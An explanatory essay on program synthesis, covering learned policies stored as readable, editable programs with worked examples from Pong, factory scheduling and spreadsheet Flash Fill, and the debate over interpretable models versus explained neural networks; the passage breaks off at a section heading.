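# Learned behaviour as editable programs: how program synthesis lets non-programmers inspect and correct what a machine has learned

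## What does it mean to learn a program instead of a set of weights?

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a computer program that meets a specification, which may be just a few examples. Researchers have used it to clean up spreadsheets, steer simulated cars and play video games. The resulting program stores what the machine has learned as lines of text, which a person can read and change. A neural network, the usual choice today, instead stores it as weights, which are numbers, often millions or billions of them, that the network multiplies its inputs by before adding up the results.

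A learned program is readable in principle, at least to some people, because it is short and its parts have names. The further claim that someone who knows the task but cannot code can use that text to correct a fault needs its own evidence.

### The basic terms

A household heating controller's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does next, such as turning on the heater below 19 degrees. Written as "if temperature < 19 then heater on, else heater off", the rule is a *programmatic policy*. Its ready-made pieces ("read temperature", "heater on", "heater off") are *primitives*. Somebody has to supply them, and they limit what any program built from them can do. A *domain-specific language*, or DSL, is a small programming language with only the operations that one kind of task needs. Here, it contains the three primitives, numbers, comparisons, "and", and if-then-else.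 Because the language is so limited, the computer has far fewer programs to search through and the reader has far less to learn.

Suppose nobody writes the rule. Instead, the householder switches the heater by hand for a week and the controller keeps a log. That log is a *specification*, the behaviour the program has to reproduce. *Synthesis* is the search through the language for a program that does so. The search might return the rule above. If the householder sleeps through cold nights, and programs in the language can also read the clock, it might return "if temperature < 19 and hour > 6". The numbers 19 and 6 are the program's *parameters* and everything around them is its *structure*. A householder who finds 19 too warm can lower it to 18 without changing anything else.

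A neural network could learn from the same log. With temperature as its only input, it might learn the numbers −2 and 38, and turn the heating on whenever −2 × temperature + 38 is above zero. This is the same threshold of 19 degrees, and a patient reader could work it out from the two numbers. Weights become unreadable when thousands of them contribute to every decision.

### One edit to a Pong controller

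Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, give an example small enough to follow in full. It is a learned policy for Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent. A match runs to 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The policy is a Python program of about thirty lines, including comments. On every tick of the game, it receives a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and speeds, and it returns one of three actions: up, down or stay put.

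An early version sent the paddle to the ball's present height and held still whenever the paddle was within 8 pixels of it. It scored −8, and the record of play showed the paddle repeatedly arriving late. The next version, put into plain words, runs like this:

```
target = ball's height + 5 × ball's vertical speed
if the paddle is more than 4 pixels above the target: move down
if the paddle is more than 4 pixels below the target: move up
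otherwise: stay put
```

This program measures height in pixels from the top of the screen, so a positive speed means that the ball is falling. Suppose the ball is at height 100 and moves down 3 pixels per tick. The early version has a target of 100. The revision has a target of 100 + 5 × 3 = 115, where the ball will be five ticks later. If the paddle is at height 106, the early version leaves it there because 6 pixels is within the tolerance of 8. It starts moving the paddle five ticks later, when the ball reaches 115. The revision starts moving it immediately.

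In the next game, the score rose from −8 to +18. In a completed match, those scores would mean a 13–21 loss and a 21–3 win. The revision changed both the aim and the tolerance, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, made this edit. After each game, it received the current program, a record of the play and the score, and wrote a new version. The instructions that Ahmed and colleagues gave it for every game include general advice to use speeds to act on where things are going rather than where they are. People therefore supplied the idea of anticipation, and the model wrote the line that applies it to Pong's ball, including the number 5.

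Those four lines don't account for bounces. When the ball is about to hit the top or bottom edge, the program computes a target beyond the wall, while the real ball turns back. Someone who has played Pong could spot this omission without knowing any Python, provided that somebody had first put the program into plain words. Skimming the Python itself is riskier. A comment beside the prediction gives a figure of roughly 10 ticks, but the code uses 5, so a reader who relies on the comment gets the wrong number.

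### Where the same knowledge would sit in a network

For comparison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a short script that trains a neural network to play Pong from the screen. The network takes a grid of 80 by 80 pixels as input and has 200 hidden neurons, the units between input and output. Its first layer alone has 6,400 × 200 = 1.28 million weights, though the network is tiny by present standards. Such a network may well learn to move the paddle ahead of the ball, but no single weight would set the lead to 5. The lead would depend on many weights together, most of which also affect what the paddle does in other situations. A person who wanted a lead of 6 would therefore have no single number to change and would have to train the network further.

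Even finding out what such a network has learned is difficult. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained networks on Pong and drew importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most influence a decision. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing, the networks' scores fell to the level of random play. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of the two correlate at above 99 percent, and the networks had come to depend on the paddle. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that altering the game is the only way to reveal such a shortcut in a network.

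Delfosse and colleagues also built agents that choose their moves by a decision tree, a branching list of tests on named objects. These agents had the same fault, and their scores collapsed just as badly when the opponent vanished. But the researchers could read the tree, and when they found a test on the distance between the two paddles, they noticed that something was wrong.

Once someone can see the fault, the repair may be very small. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) extracted a Pong program from a trained network and found that one of its six tests used the opponent's height. They replaced it with the ball's height, without retraining. The edited program played the ordinary game as well as before, and it kept its score in a version where the opponent freezes after each return. People made this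 edit themselves, but they were the machine-learning researchers who had built the system.

### Programs that act, programs that explain, and models that write code

A program can produce a machine's behaviour or merely describe it, and the test is whether editing the program changes what the machine does. If someone changes the 5 in the Pong controller to a 6, the paddle moves differently on the next tick, because nothing else chooses the moves. The program that Kohler and colleagues extracted also passes this test. It began as an imitation of a network, but the network is no longer needed after the extraction.

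Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used programs to describe attention heads, the components of a language model that determine how strongly each word draws on the other words in the text. They showed one language model a summary of what a head in another model attends to, and had it write a Python program that reproduces the pattern from the text alone. Editing such a program changes only the description, because the network does not run the program.

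The description may also be wrong. Hayes and colleagues measured the overlap between how each program and head distribute attention, with 100 percent meaning they do so identically. With the best available program for each head, the overlap averaged 69 percent for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 79 percent for the larger Llama-3B. For almost 96 percent of GPT-2's heads, the best-fitting program was written for another head. The researchers take this as a sign that a few general programs fit many heads, which is plausible, but it is also a reason not to treat the program written for a head as the true account of that head.

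A program written to describe part of a model can sometimes also replace it. Hayes and colleagues went on to remove heads and run the programs in their place. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16 percent on average. An edit to one of those programs would change what the model does, though the rest of the model is still weights. The result somewhat overstates how well the programs work, because the researchers replaced the best-matched heads first and some of those hardly mattered. In TinyLlama, one of the models tested, switching off the same heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone.

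When a language model writes the code, the synthesiser is itself a very large network whose weights nobody can read. Users can still inspect and correct the learned behaviour if the model produces a program that runs without it. The Pong program works this way, with no language model running during the game. Ahmed and colleagues compare this with ReAct, a 2023 method in which the language model itself picks every move. ReAct produces no program to open. A user can reword the instructions and see whether the play improves, but this gives much less precise control than changing a number in a line of code.

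### A short history

The wish to let people instruct computers without writing code goes back at least to Pygmalion, a system that David Canfield Smith completed in 1975. In *Pygmalion*, a chapter of a 1993 book, Smith credits the system with introducing both icons and *programming by demonstration*, in which the user shows the machine what to do and the machine turns this into a program. He wrote that icons had caught on, but that no practical system had yet proved the worth of programming by demonstration. *Eager*, Cypher's chapter in the same book, gives the example of someone whose department decides to meet every Monday, and who has to page through the calendar and paste the meeting into each week by hand. The computer could do this easily, but most users do not know how to program it.

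Meanwhile, a more mathematical line of research, *inductive programming*, studied how to infer programs from incomplete specifications such as pairs of inputs and outputs. By about 1990 its systems could learn a sorting procedure from examples, given suitable background knowledge, but later progress on programs of that kind disappointed researchers. Success with the public came from a narrower task, rearranging text in spreadsheet cells. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) presents a small language for this task and a search that finds a fitting program in a fraction of a second. Microsoft built the work into Excel 2013 as Flash Fill. The user types an example or two of what a column should contain, and Excel fills in the rest. Flash Fill shows the filled cells but not the program, so users benefit from synthesis without reading what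 it produced, and they correct it by typing over a wrong cell.

Later work learned programs as policies for machines that act over time. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, had a computer search for programs that drive a simulated racing car. They wrote a DSL for the purpose and a *sketch*, a template that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves the conditions and numbers open. One resulting program controls acceleration. Its text shows at a glance that it uses only two of the 29 sensors available to it, the car's position across the track and the engine speed. It also multiplies the engine speed's distance from a target by 3.97 and its latest change by 48.79, which will mean something to a control engineer but little to most drivers. The paper defines interpretability by the language and the sketch, not by whether a reader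 understands the program. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, an overlapping team (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) let a policy improve partly as a network and repeatedly turned it back into a short program.

From about 2023, language models took over much of the search for programs. Code as Policies, from that year, turned everyday-language commands into robot programs built from ready-made primitives. LLM-GS, in 2025, had a model draft a policy, translated the draft into a domain-specific language (DSL) and improved it there by search. The 2026 Pong controller is written in Python, a general-purpose language, instead of a DSL. This lets a learned program express more, but a reader may need to know more to understand it. Someone who has learned the dozen operations of a small DSL can read every program the search might return, whereas a model writing Python may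 use any construct in the language.

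## Why would anyone prefer a small program?

People who favour small programs say that one can trace a program's decisions, correct it one rule at a time, prove things about it, learn it from little data and give it to somebody else. Each claim holds only if the program has a particular feature. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) presents a learned factory scheduler small enough that a reader can check most of these claims by hand.

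In the factory, each job is a series of operations, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. The aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple *dispatching rules* to decide which job goes next, and the learned program switches between three of them:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0:
    take the job with the most work remaining
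else if −1.11 − 0.24 LD + 1.66 AM + 1.35 AO − 1.98 JD + 1.46 ST > 0:
    take the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    take the job whose next operation is shortest
```

The five inputs lie between 0 and 1. AM is the share of machines available, and AO is the share of operations available. The other three measure unevenness, with 0 meaning no difference. LD compares the machines' loads, JD compares the work left in each job, and ST compares the lengths of the remaining operations.

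### Tracing a decision

Suppose LD and AM are 0.5, AO is 0.1, JD is 0.4 and ST is 0.9. The first sum is −0.897, so the program moves on to the second. That sum is 0.257, so the program takes the job with the fewest operations remaining.

A supervisor may ask why the program didn't choose the job with the most work. The largest term in the first sum is ST's, at −1.656. Without it, the sum would be 0.759, and dividing that by 1.84 shows that the choice would have flipped if ST had been below about 0.41. In other words, the operations differ too much in length for the program to choose that job. One could look for the same threshold in a neural network by rerunning it with different inputs, but that takes trial and error, while the program gives the exact value in one division. The trace does not show whether the choice was good or why the search settled on 1.84.

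### Correcting one rule

Only one branch of the scheduler runs at a time. If the supervisor replaces the dispatching rule in the first branch, the program's choice can change only in states where the first sum is positive. The whole schedule may still change a good deal, because a different choice now leads to different states later.

Editing a condition has wider effects. Suppose the supervisor wants the most-work rule in the case above and weakens ST's coefficient from −1.84 to −0.8. The first sum rises to 0.039, which fixes the case, but the coefficient applies in every state. With LD, AO and ST at their values in this case, the original program never uses the most-work rule, whatever AM and JD are. The edited program uses it whenever AM and JD add up to less than about 0.95. Adding a rule at the top that covers only the troublesome circumstances would be safer, though each such correction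 makes the program longer.

Retraining a neural network has the same side effect on a much larger scale, because most weights affect many decisions. Engineers can limit the damage by mixing in old examples, and they can test afterwards, but the tests only cover the cases they thought to include.

Some learned "programs" have this problem too. In *DiPRL* (2026), Hu, Zhang and Baier examine a training method that keeps a weighted mixture of many programs, all of which influence every action. In a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, the mixture earned an average reward of 363. When they cut it down to its likeliest program, with all-or-nothing conditions, it lost branches that had contributed to its behaviour, and the reward fell to −506.

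### Proving something about every case

A test covers some cases, while a proof can cover all of them. Take this property of the scheduler: whenever AM, JD and ST are all at most 0.25, it takes the job with the most work remaining. LD and AO can only raise the first sum, so the worst value for both is 0. The other three lower it, so their worst value is 0.25. The smallest possible sum is therefore

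1.00 − 0.84 × 0.25 − 0.84 × 0.25 − 1.84 × 0.25 = 0.12,

which is above zero, so the first branch always applies.

Hu and colleagues remark that the program tends to avoid the most-work rule when ST is high, but the same arithmetic reveals exceptions. With LD at 1, AM at 0.1, AO at 0.2, JD at 0 and ST at its maximum of 1, the first sum is 0.106 and the rule applies. Someone who knows the factory would have to judge whether it can ever reach that state. The paper's "policy verification" is a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions, which cannot rule out such exceptions.

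For longer programs, software can prove properties automatically. Verma and colleagues used it on the racing-car program described earlier, and proved that the acceleration command changes by no more than 0.49 from one step to the next if the last few engine-speed readings are nearly constant. They also proved that the command always stays between about −55 and 53, which they admit is not much use because the simulator clips the command to a narrower range. Neither result shows that the car stays on the track, since that also depends on how the car and the road behave, and a proof would need a model of both.

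Verma and colleagues also trained a neural network for the same task, with three layers of 600 neurons each, but the verification tools of 2018 could not handle it. But Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, verified properties of smaller networks, with two layers of at most 16 neurons, and found that the time needed rose steeply with size. Ease of verification therefore depends largely on size, and programs are easier to verify mainly because they tend to be small.

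### Learning from few examples

A restricted language allows fewer programs, so it takes fewer examples to single out the right one. Suppose a controller observes five yes-or-no facts and decides whether to switch something on. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible situations, so without any restriction there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. Even after examples of 31 different situations, two rules remain, and they disagree about the last one.

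Now suppose the language allows only rules that copy one of the facts, reverse one, or always give the same answer. That leaves 12 programs, and four well-chosen examples are enough to single one out. Four are enough only because we assume the right rule is among the 12. If the right rule joins two facts with "and", no number of examples will produce it. Worse, the first four examples may happen to fit one of the 12, and then nothing shows that the chosen rule is wrong.

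Restrictions help in practice too. When Verma and colleagues searched without the sketch that fixed the general shape of their programs, they found none in twelve hours that could finish a lap. Hu and colleagues gave their method 100 practice schedules per problem and a neural network 10,000. Both chose among the same kind of dispatching rules, and the programs did better on average in all 16 groups of problems from two standard collections. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, for instance, the programs' schedules were 13.6 percent longer than the best known ones, while the network's were 17.0 percent longer.

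This striking result comes from training on each problem separately and scoring on that same problem, so it shows how fast the search is but not how well a program carries over to new problems. The later section on learning from reward covers that question. The network was also at a disadvantage because it got feedback only at the end of each schedule, which is hard for its training method to use.

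### Keeping a program and handing it on

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints an entire learned model in four lines. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that takes more than 130 inputs and is used in US courts.

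Anyone who reads the four lines can see that they don't take into account how serious the current charge is. Neither does COMPAS, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A program with fewer inputs also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with 3 percent of forms with three.

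Experts designed COMPAS, however, and it is not a neural network. Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. A company could keep a four-line program secret just as easily, and it has a reason to, because few customers would pay for each prediction from a model they could copy onto a card.

Versions of a written program are also easy to compare. With the two versions of the Pong controller side by side, a reader can see at once that both the aim and the tolerance changed. Two versions of a retrained network may differ in nearly every weight, and a reader can learn very little about how the play has changed by looking at a list of the differences.

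### Why not explain the network afterwards?

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not rely on a neural network with an explanation added, although many researchers prefer this approach. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the network. If it matched the network in every case, it could replace the network, so if the network is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the network 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

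A simple model that reproduces another model's outputs may not use the same information. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a model can imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS never does.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least where the data are tables of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1 percent of one another on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance much more by reading the models to find and correct problems in the data.

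Rudin's objection about fidelity applies to programs that only describe a network, such as the ones that Hayes and colleagues wrote for attention heads, but not to a program that replaces the network. A replacement that imitates the network badly may perform worse, but it still accurately describes what the machine does. Programmatic policies are uncommon. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and lists three that learn a program directly and five that use one to imitate an existing policy, against 27 that use decision trees.

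*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) accepts Rudin's argument for tables of data, but points out that readable models may not be possible for images and sound, and that a system already in use can only be explained after the fact. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), more interpretable designs for language models also often perform worse.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can help even if it is only approximate. It cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions rose by 4.7 percentage points when the AI highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced it. This is evidence that the highlights were useful, but it doesn't show that they described the model accurately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg,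 2020) describes a hypothetical text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these explanations than without them, but would learn nothing about how the classifier works.

An approximate explanation of a model may be enough for a doctor deciding whether to accept a prediction. Someone who wants to correct the model needs more, because editing the explanation doesn't change the model. Rudin's side has the better argument on this point, which is the one that matters most for editable programs.

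Jacovi and Goldberg also warn Rudin's side that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. Researchers once took a language model's attention weights to be a built-in explanation of its output, but later tests cast doubt on that. A program that runs the machine is less open to this doubt because its text is the computation, though its names and comments can still mislead readers.

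### A neural network is also a program

The most serious objection is that the same argument applies to neural networks, because they are programs too. A network is made of multiplications, additions and, in the most common kind, a test at each neuron that passes on the sum if it is above zero and passes on zero otherwise. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward network of this kind, in which signals travel only from input to output, is exactly equivalent to a decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each branch. Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024) do the reverse in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, encoding a decision tree as a network that makes exactly the same decisions.

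Rewriting a network as a tree does not make it readable. Karpathy's Pong network has 200 hidden neurons, each either on or off, so the equivalent tree could have up to 2²⁰⁰ branches, a number with 61 digits. At the other extreme, the two formats are hard to tell apart. In *DiPRL*, Hu and colleagues show a learned program for CartPole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright:

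```
if −0.16 − 0.31 f0 − 2.1 f1 − 6.6 f2 − 2.3 f3 > 0: left, else right
```

It achieves the maximum score. It is also, term for term, what a single artificial neuron computes.

Kohler and colleagues tested the objection by putting different kinds of policy into the same format. They trained roughly 40,000 small trees, linear formulas and neural networks to imitate larger networks, then wrote out samples of each kind as plain Python, with every step of arithmetic spelled out. They used the time each program took to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing a decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole program. Trees ran faster than networks because a decision uses only one path through the tree, but networks were sometimes shorter. No readers took part, so the study measured complexity rather than understanding, but its results don't support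 the idea that one format is always more readable.

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a long rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) compares two rule-learning methods on three datasets where they perform about equally well. One needed fewer than 30 rules on average, and the other needed 5 to 50 times as many.

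So the format doesn't guarantee that a program is readable. The program also has to be short, and its names have to be meaningful and accurate. The names f0 to f3 mean nothing to a reader until someone explains that they stand for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. The scheduler's LD is short for "machine load balance", but its formula gives 0 when the loads are equal and rises as they become less balanced, so a factory manager who trusted the name would read the effect of that term backwards.

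The program also needs a vocabulary that its readers already use. The scheduler's actions are easy to read in a factory, where people have used rules like "Take the job with the most work remaining" for decades. The weighted sum that determines when to apply the rule is probably hard to read, since few people are used to subtracting 1.84 times one kind of unevenness from 0.79 times another.

Researchers who propose programmatic policies seldom check any of this with readers. Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that experiments cannot easily demonstrate interpretability, and called their policies human-readable by construction. Eight years later, *Scheduling That Speaks* describes its programs as easier for people to understand, verify and edit. Hu and colleagues asked a language model to explain one of them, reported no test in which anyone edited one, and left studies with people to future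 work. They did the same in *DiPRL*, and warned that people may trust a policy too much because its syntax is readable, even if nobody has validated its behaviour.

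## How is a program found from a few examples, and which one is chosen?

To synthesize a program from examples, the computer first has to find programs that reproduce the examples. It then has to choose one, because many programs usually fit the same examples but give different outputs for other inputs.

### Trying programs in order of size

The simplest method is to try every program in the language, shortest first. Take a language that contains an input x, the numbers 1 and 2, addition and multiplication. The user gives two examples: 2 should become 5, and 5 should become 11.

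The search starts with the one-piece programs x, 1 and 2, and all three fail. It then joins pairs of them with + or ×, which makes 18 programs, such as x + 1 and 2 × x. These fail too, but the search can use them to build longer programs. Many are redundant. For instance, x + x and 2 × x both turn 2 into 4 and 5 into 10, so the search keeps only one of them. After it merges programs that give the same outputs on both examples, only six of the 18 are new. There are 216 programs with three pieces, but the search now has to try only 72, including x + x + 1, which fits both examples.

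The search may merge programs that differ on inputs the examples don't cover. If the user had given only the first example, the search would also have merged x + x with x × x, because both turn 2 into 4. A new example can therefore force the search to separate programs it had merged.

Merging also only delays the explosion in the number of programs. *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a synthesiser for regular expressions, which are patterns that specify which text to accept. The synthesiser starts with a blank, replaces it with each operator in the language, and drops any partial pattern that can no longer fit the examples. It can try more than 20,000 patterns in 20 seconds, but in 100 minutes it could not find one for comma-separated lists of numbers.

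### Solving for the unknowns

A *constraint solver*, software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, can often work out the numbers in a program directly, which avoids the waste of trying them one at a time. Suppose the program has the form a × x + b, with a and b unknown. The two examples become 2a + b = 5 and 5a + b = 11, and the only solution is a = 2 and b = 1.

Solvers slow down as the number of conditions grows, so many synthesisers start with a few examples and add more only as needed. Given only the condition 2a + b = 5, the solver might return a = 0 and b = 5, a program that always outputs 5. A checker then looks for an input on which this program is wrong. It finds that input 5 should give 11, adds this *counterexample* to the conditions, and runs the solver again. The loop ends when the checker finds no more mistakes.

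This works well when the checker has a full description of the right behaviour. Spreadsheet users have no such description, so they have to find the counterexamples themselves.

### How FlashFill stores its programs

Gulwani's 2011 method, the basis of Flash Fill in Excel, works backwards from the output instead of trying programs one by one. Suppose a user has a column of names and types "Hopper, G." next to "Grace Hopper". A program in Gulwani's language joins pieces of text, each either fixed or copied from the input.

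The output has ten characters, with nine gaps between them. A program may or may not start a new piece at each gap, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to cut the output into pieces. One of them is "Hopper", then a comma and a space, then "G", then a full stop.

The method builds a graph instead of listing all 512 ways to cut up the output. The graph has 11 points, one before each character and one at the end, and an edge runs from every point to every later one. That makes 11 × 10 ÷ 2 = 55 edges, one for each possible piece. Each route from the first point to the last is one way to cut up the output. Many routes use the edge for "Hopper", but the method works out how to produce "Hopper" only once.

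Each edge holds all the ways of producing its piece. "Hopper" might be fixed text, or it might be copied from the cell. The copy might start after the first space, at the second capital letter, at the beginning of the last word, or six characters before the end. It might stop at the end of the cell, the last word or the second word. Any start can go with any stop, so these seven entries stand for 4 × 3 = 12 ways of copying "Hopper". The options on different edges multiply along each route, so if every edge held just two, the graph would store 110 options and stand for 39,366 programs. In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, Mayer, Soares and colleagues (2015) put the number of programs that can fit a user's examples as high as 10³⁰.

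If the user adds a second example, "Ada Lovelace" to "Lovelace, A.", the method builds another graph and keeps only the programs that appear in both. This eliminates the fixed text "Hopper" and the rule that starts six characters before the end. "Alan Turing" would have been a less useful example because Turing also has six letters, so it would not have eliminated that rule.

When no single sequence of pieces fits every example, the method sorts the examples into groups, finds a program for each group, and looks for a test that tells the groups apart. Gulwani describes a list of phone numbers in which some lack an area code and should get 425. The test here is whether the cell contains at least three separate numbers, and the resulting program has an "if" with two branches.

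Gulwani tried the method on more than 100 problems, many of them from Excel help forums, and none needed more than four rounds of examples.

### When the surviving programs disagree

Hopper and Lovelace both appear in the column with two-part names, so these programs fit both examples:

```
Program A: the last word, a comma and a space, the first letter, a full stop
Program B: the second word, a comma and a space, the first letter, a full stop
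```

For "Grace Brewster Hopper", program A correctly gives "Hopper, G.", while program B gives "Brewster, G.". Both are wrong for "Ursula Le Guin", where A gives "Guin, U." and B gives "Le, U.". A program that copies everything after the first space would get Le Guin right, but it would turn Hopper into "Brewster Hopper, G.". The two examples give no basis for choosing between these programs.

A program can also give the right answer on every row by testing for the wrong thing. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to count visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures". The tool filled the column correctly, but its program tested whether the address contained six slashes instead of looking for the word. Exactly those pages happened to have six slashes, but the program would also count a page equally deep in another folder. A user might well notice this by reading the program, but could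 not notice it by checking only the filled column.

### Choosing one program

Most synthesisers rank simple programs above complex ones. Gulwani wrote his ranking rules by hand and acknowledges that some are subjective. They rank fewer pieces above more, copied text above fixed text, and positions defined by the surrounding text above positions defined by a fixed count of characters. After the first example, these rules already rank copying a word above typing "Hopper" every time. But "last word" and "second word" are equally simple, so the rules do not separate them.

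Designers can also have a computer learn the preferences from past tasks for which they know the right program. The computer scores programs on features such as the amount of fixed text, and adjusts the weight of each feature until the right programs tend to score highest. If past users usually wanted surnames, "last word" would probably rank above "second word". This helps users whose tasks resemble the earlier ones.

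Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, treat the choice as a problem of probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a program given the examples is proportional to

prior × likelihood.

The *prior* is the program's probability before anyone has seen the examples. The *likelihood* is the probability of the examples if that program is the right one. Chan and Cotterell set the likelihood to 1 if the program reproduces every example and 0 if it does not.

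Suppose the prior is 0.5 for "last word", 0.2 for "second word", 0.1 for "everything after the first space", and 0.2 for all the programs that fail an example. Removing the failures leaves a total of 0.8, and dividing by that total gives 62.5 percent for "last word", 25 percent for "second word" and 12.5 percent for "everything after the first space". With this kind of likelihood, the examples rule out programs but don't change the proportions among the rest, so the ranking of the remaining programs depends only on the prior. Preferring the shortest program amounts to using a prior that falls with length.

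The likelihood can do more if it also reflects how people choose examples. Suppose the column has only two names and the machine is considering three programs:

| Program | Katherine Johnson | Grace Brewster Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Last word | Johnson | Hopper |
| Second word | Johnson | Brewster |
| Longest word | Katherine | Brewster |

The user types "Johnson" in the first row, which rules out "longest word". A user who wanted the last word could have typed "Hopper" in the other row, which no other program outputs. A user who wanted the second word could not have identified that program with either row alone, because "Johnson" also fits "last word" and "Brewster" also fits "longest word". Choosing the first row is therefore weak evidence for "second word".

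Suppose a machine picks at random among the programs that fit, and users choose each row in proportion to the chance that the machine would then pick the program they want. For users who want the last word, that chance is 1/2 with the Johnson row and 1 with the Hopper row, so they choose the Johnson row a third of the time. For users who want the second word, it is 1/2 with either row, so they choose the Johnson row half the time. If the two programs started out equally probable, then after a user chooses the Johnson row, "second word" has a probability of 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 60 percent.

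This reasoning assumes that users know which programs the machine could choose from and pick examples to help it. Many people will fill in the top row because it comes first. Their choice of row is then no evidence of which program they want, and by treating it as evidence the machine has moved towards what is probably the wrong program.

### Asking the user

The user can often settle what the examples leave open, so the system does not have to find the one right program. Some differences between programs also don't matter. If every name in the column has two parts, "last word" and "second word" give the same result. Gulwani's prototype therefore runs all the programs that fit the examples on every row and highlights the cells where their outputs differ. The user checks those cells and can pick another program's output from a list.

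Chan and Cotterell go further and have the system choose the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most. In the example with three surviving programs, asking about "Grace Brewster Hopper" would separate all three, while asking about "Alan Turing" would separate none.

They also prove that if no answer is ever more than 50 percent likely beforehand, the algorithm asks at most nine questions when the program the user wants has a prior probability of one in a thousand. By comparison, a user would have to check about 300 random cells to have a 95 percent chance of catching an error from a program that is wrong in 1 percent of cases. The algorithm can still return the wrong program if one with a higher prior fits every answer.

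The algorithm stops as soon as one group of equivalent programs has more than half of the probability. With the numbers above, "last word" already has 62.5 percent, so the algorithm would stop and the user would get no questions. Even if the prior were perfectly accurate, that choice would be wrong three times in eight. That might be acceptable for a mailing list, but a payroll would need a higher threshold.

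On CodeARC, a collection of programming problems, the method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model without it, and it used up to 10.5 fewer examples. But the answers to its questions came from running the hidden functions, so they were always correct. If a person gave one wrong answer, the right program would fail to match it and its probability would drop to zero.

Mayer and colleagues tested the use of questions in a study where participants extracted data from three text files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment. Participants used a different version of the tool for each file. The basic version let them highlight examples and see what the program extracted. The second also described the program in English and offered alternatives for each part of it. The third instead compared the current program with up to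 ten others, found the first place where two of them gave different results, and asked the participant which text it should highlight there.

Participants made fewer errors with questions than with the basic version (p = 0.01, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a hundred studies). They also made fewer with the English description and alternatives, but that difference just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.06). Neither addition significantly changed how long the tasks took. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the usefulness of questions at 5.4 and of the program view at 4.2.

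Almost everyone used the questions when they were available, but only 13 of the 29 participants opened the program view. Nine of those 13 did not report using the alternatives, so it is doubtful that reading or changing the program caused the drop in errors. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people with this version may just have looked at the screen more carefully. One participant with more than ten years of programming experience found the program understandable but could not tell how to change it.

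The study shows little about non-programmers, because only one of the 29 people who finished it had never programmed. More than 50 others started but gave up, and those who stayed were probably more patient, and perhaps more skilled, than those who left.

The form of the question matters too. Zhang and colleagues recall that when Peridot, an early system, asked users to confirm its guesses, they tended to answer yes to everything. Asking people to choose between two highlighted pieces of text avoids that problem because neither answer is more polite. Asking questions can also reduce how many examples are needed. In a doctoral thesis, Mayer proved that for one class of programs, which turn tree-shaped data into text, the number grows in proportion to the size of the problem when the system asks questions, instead of with its cube.

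### Showing the user the search

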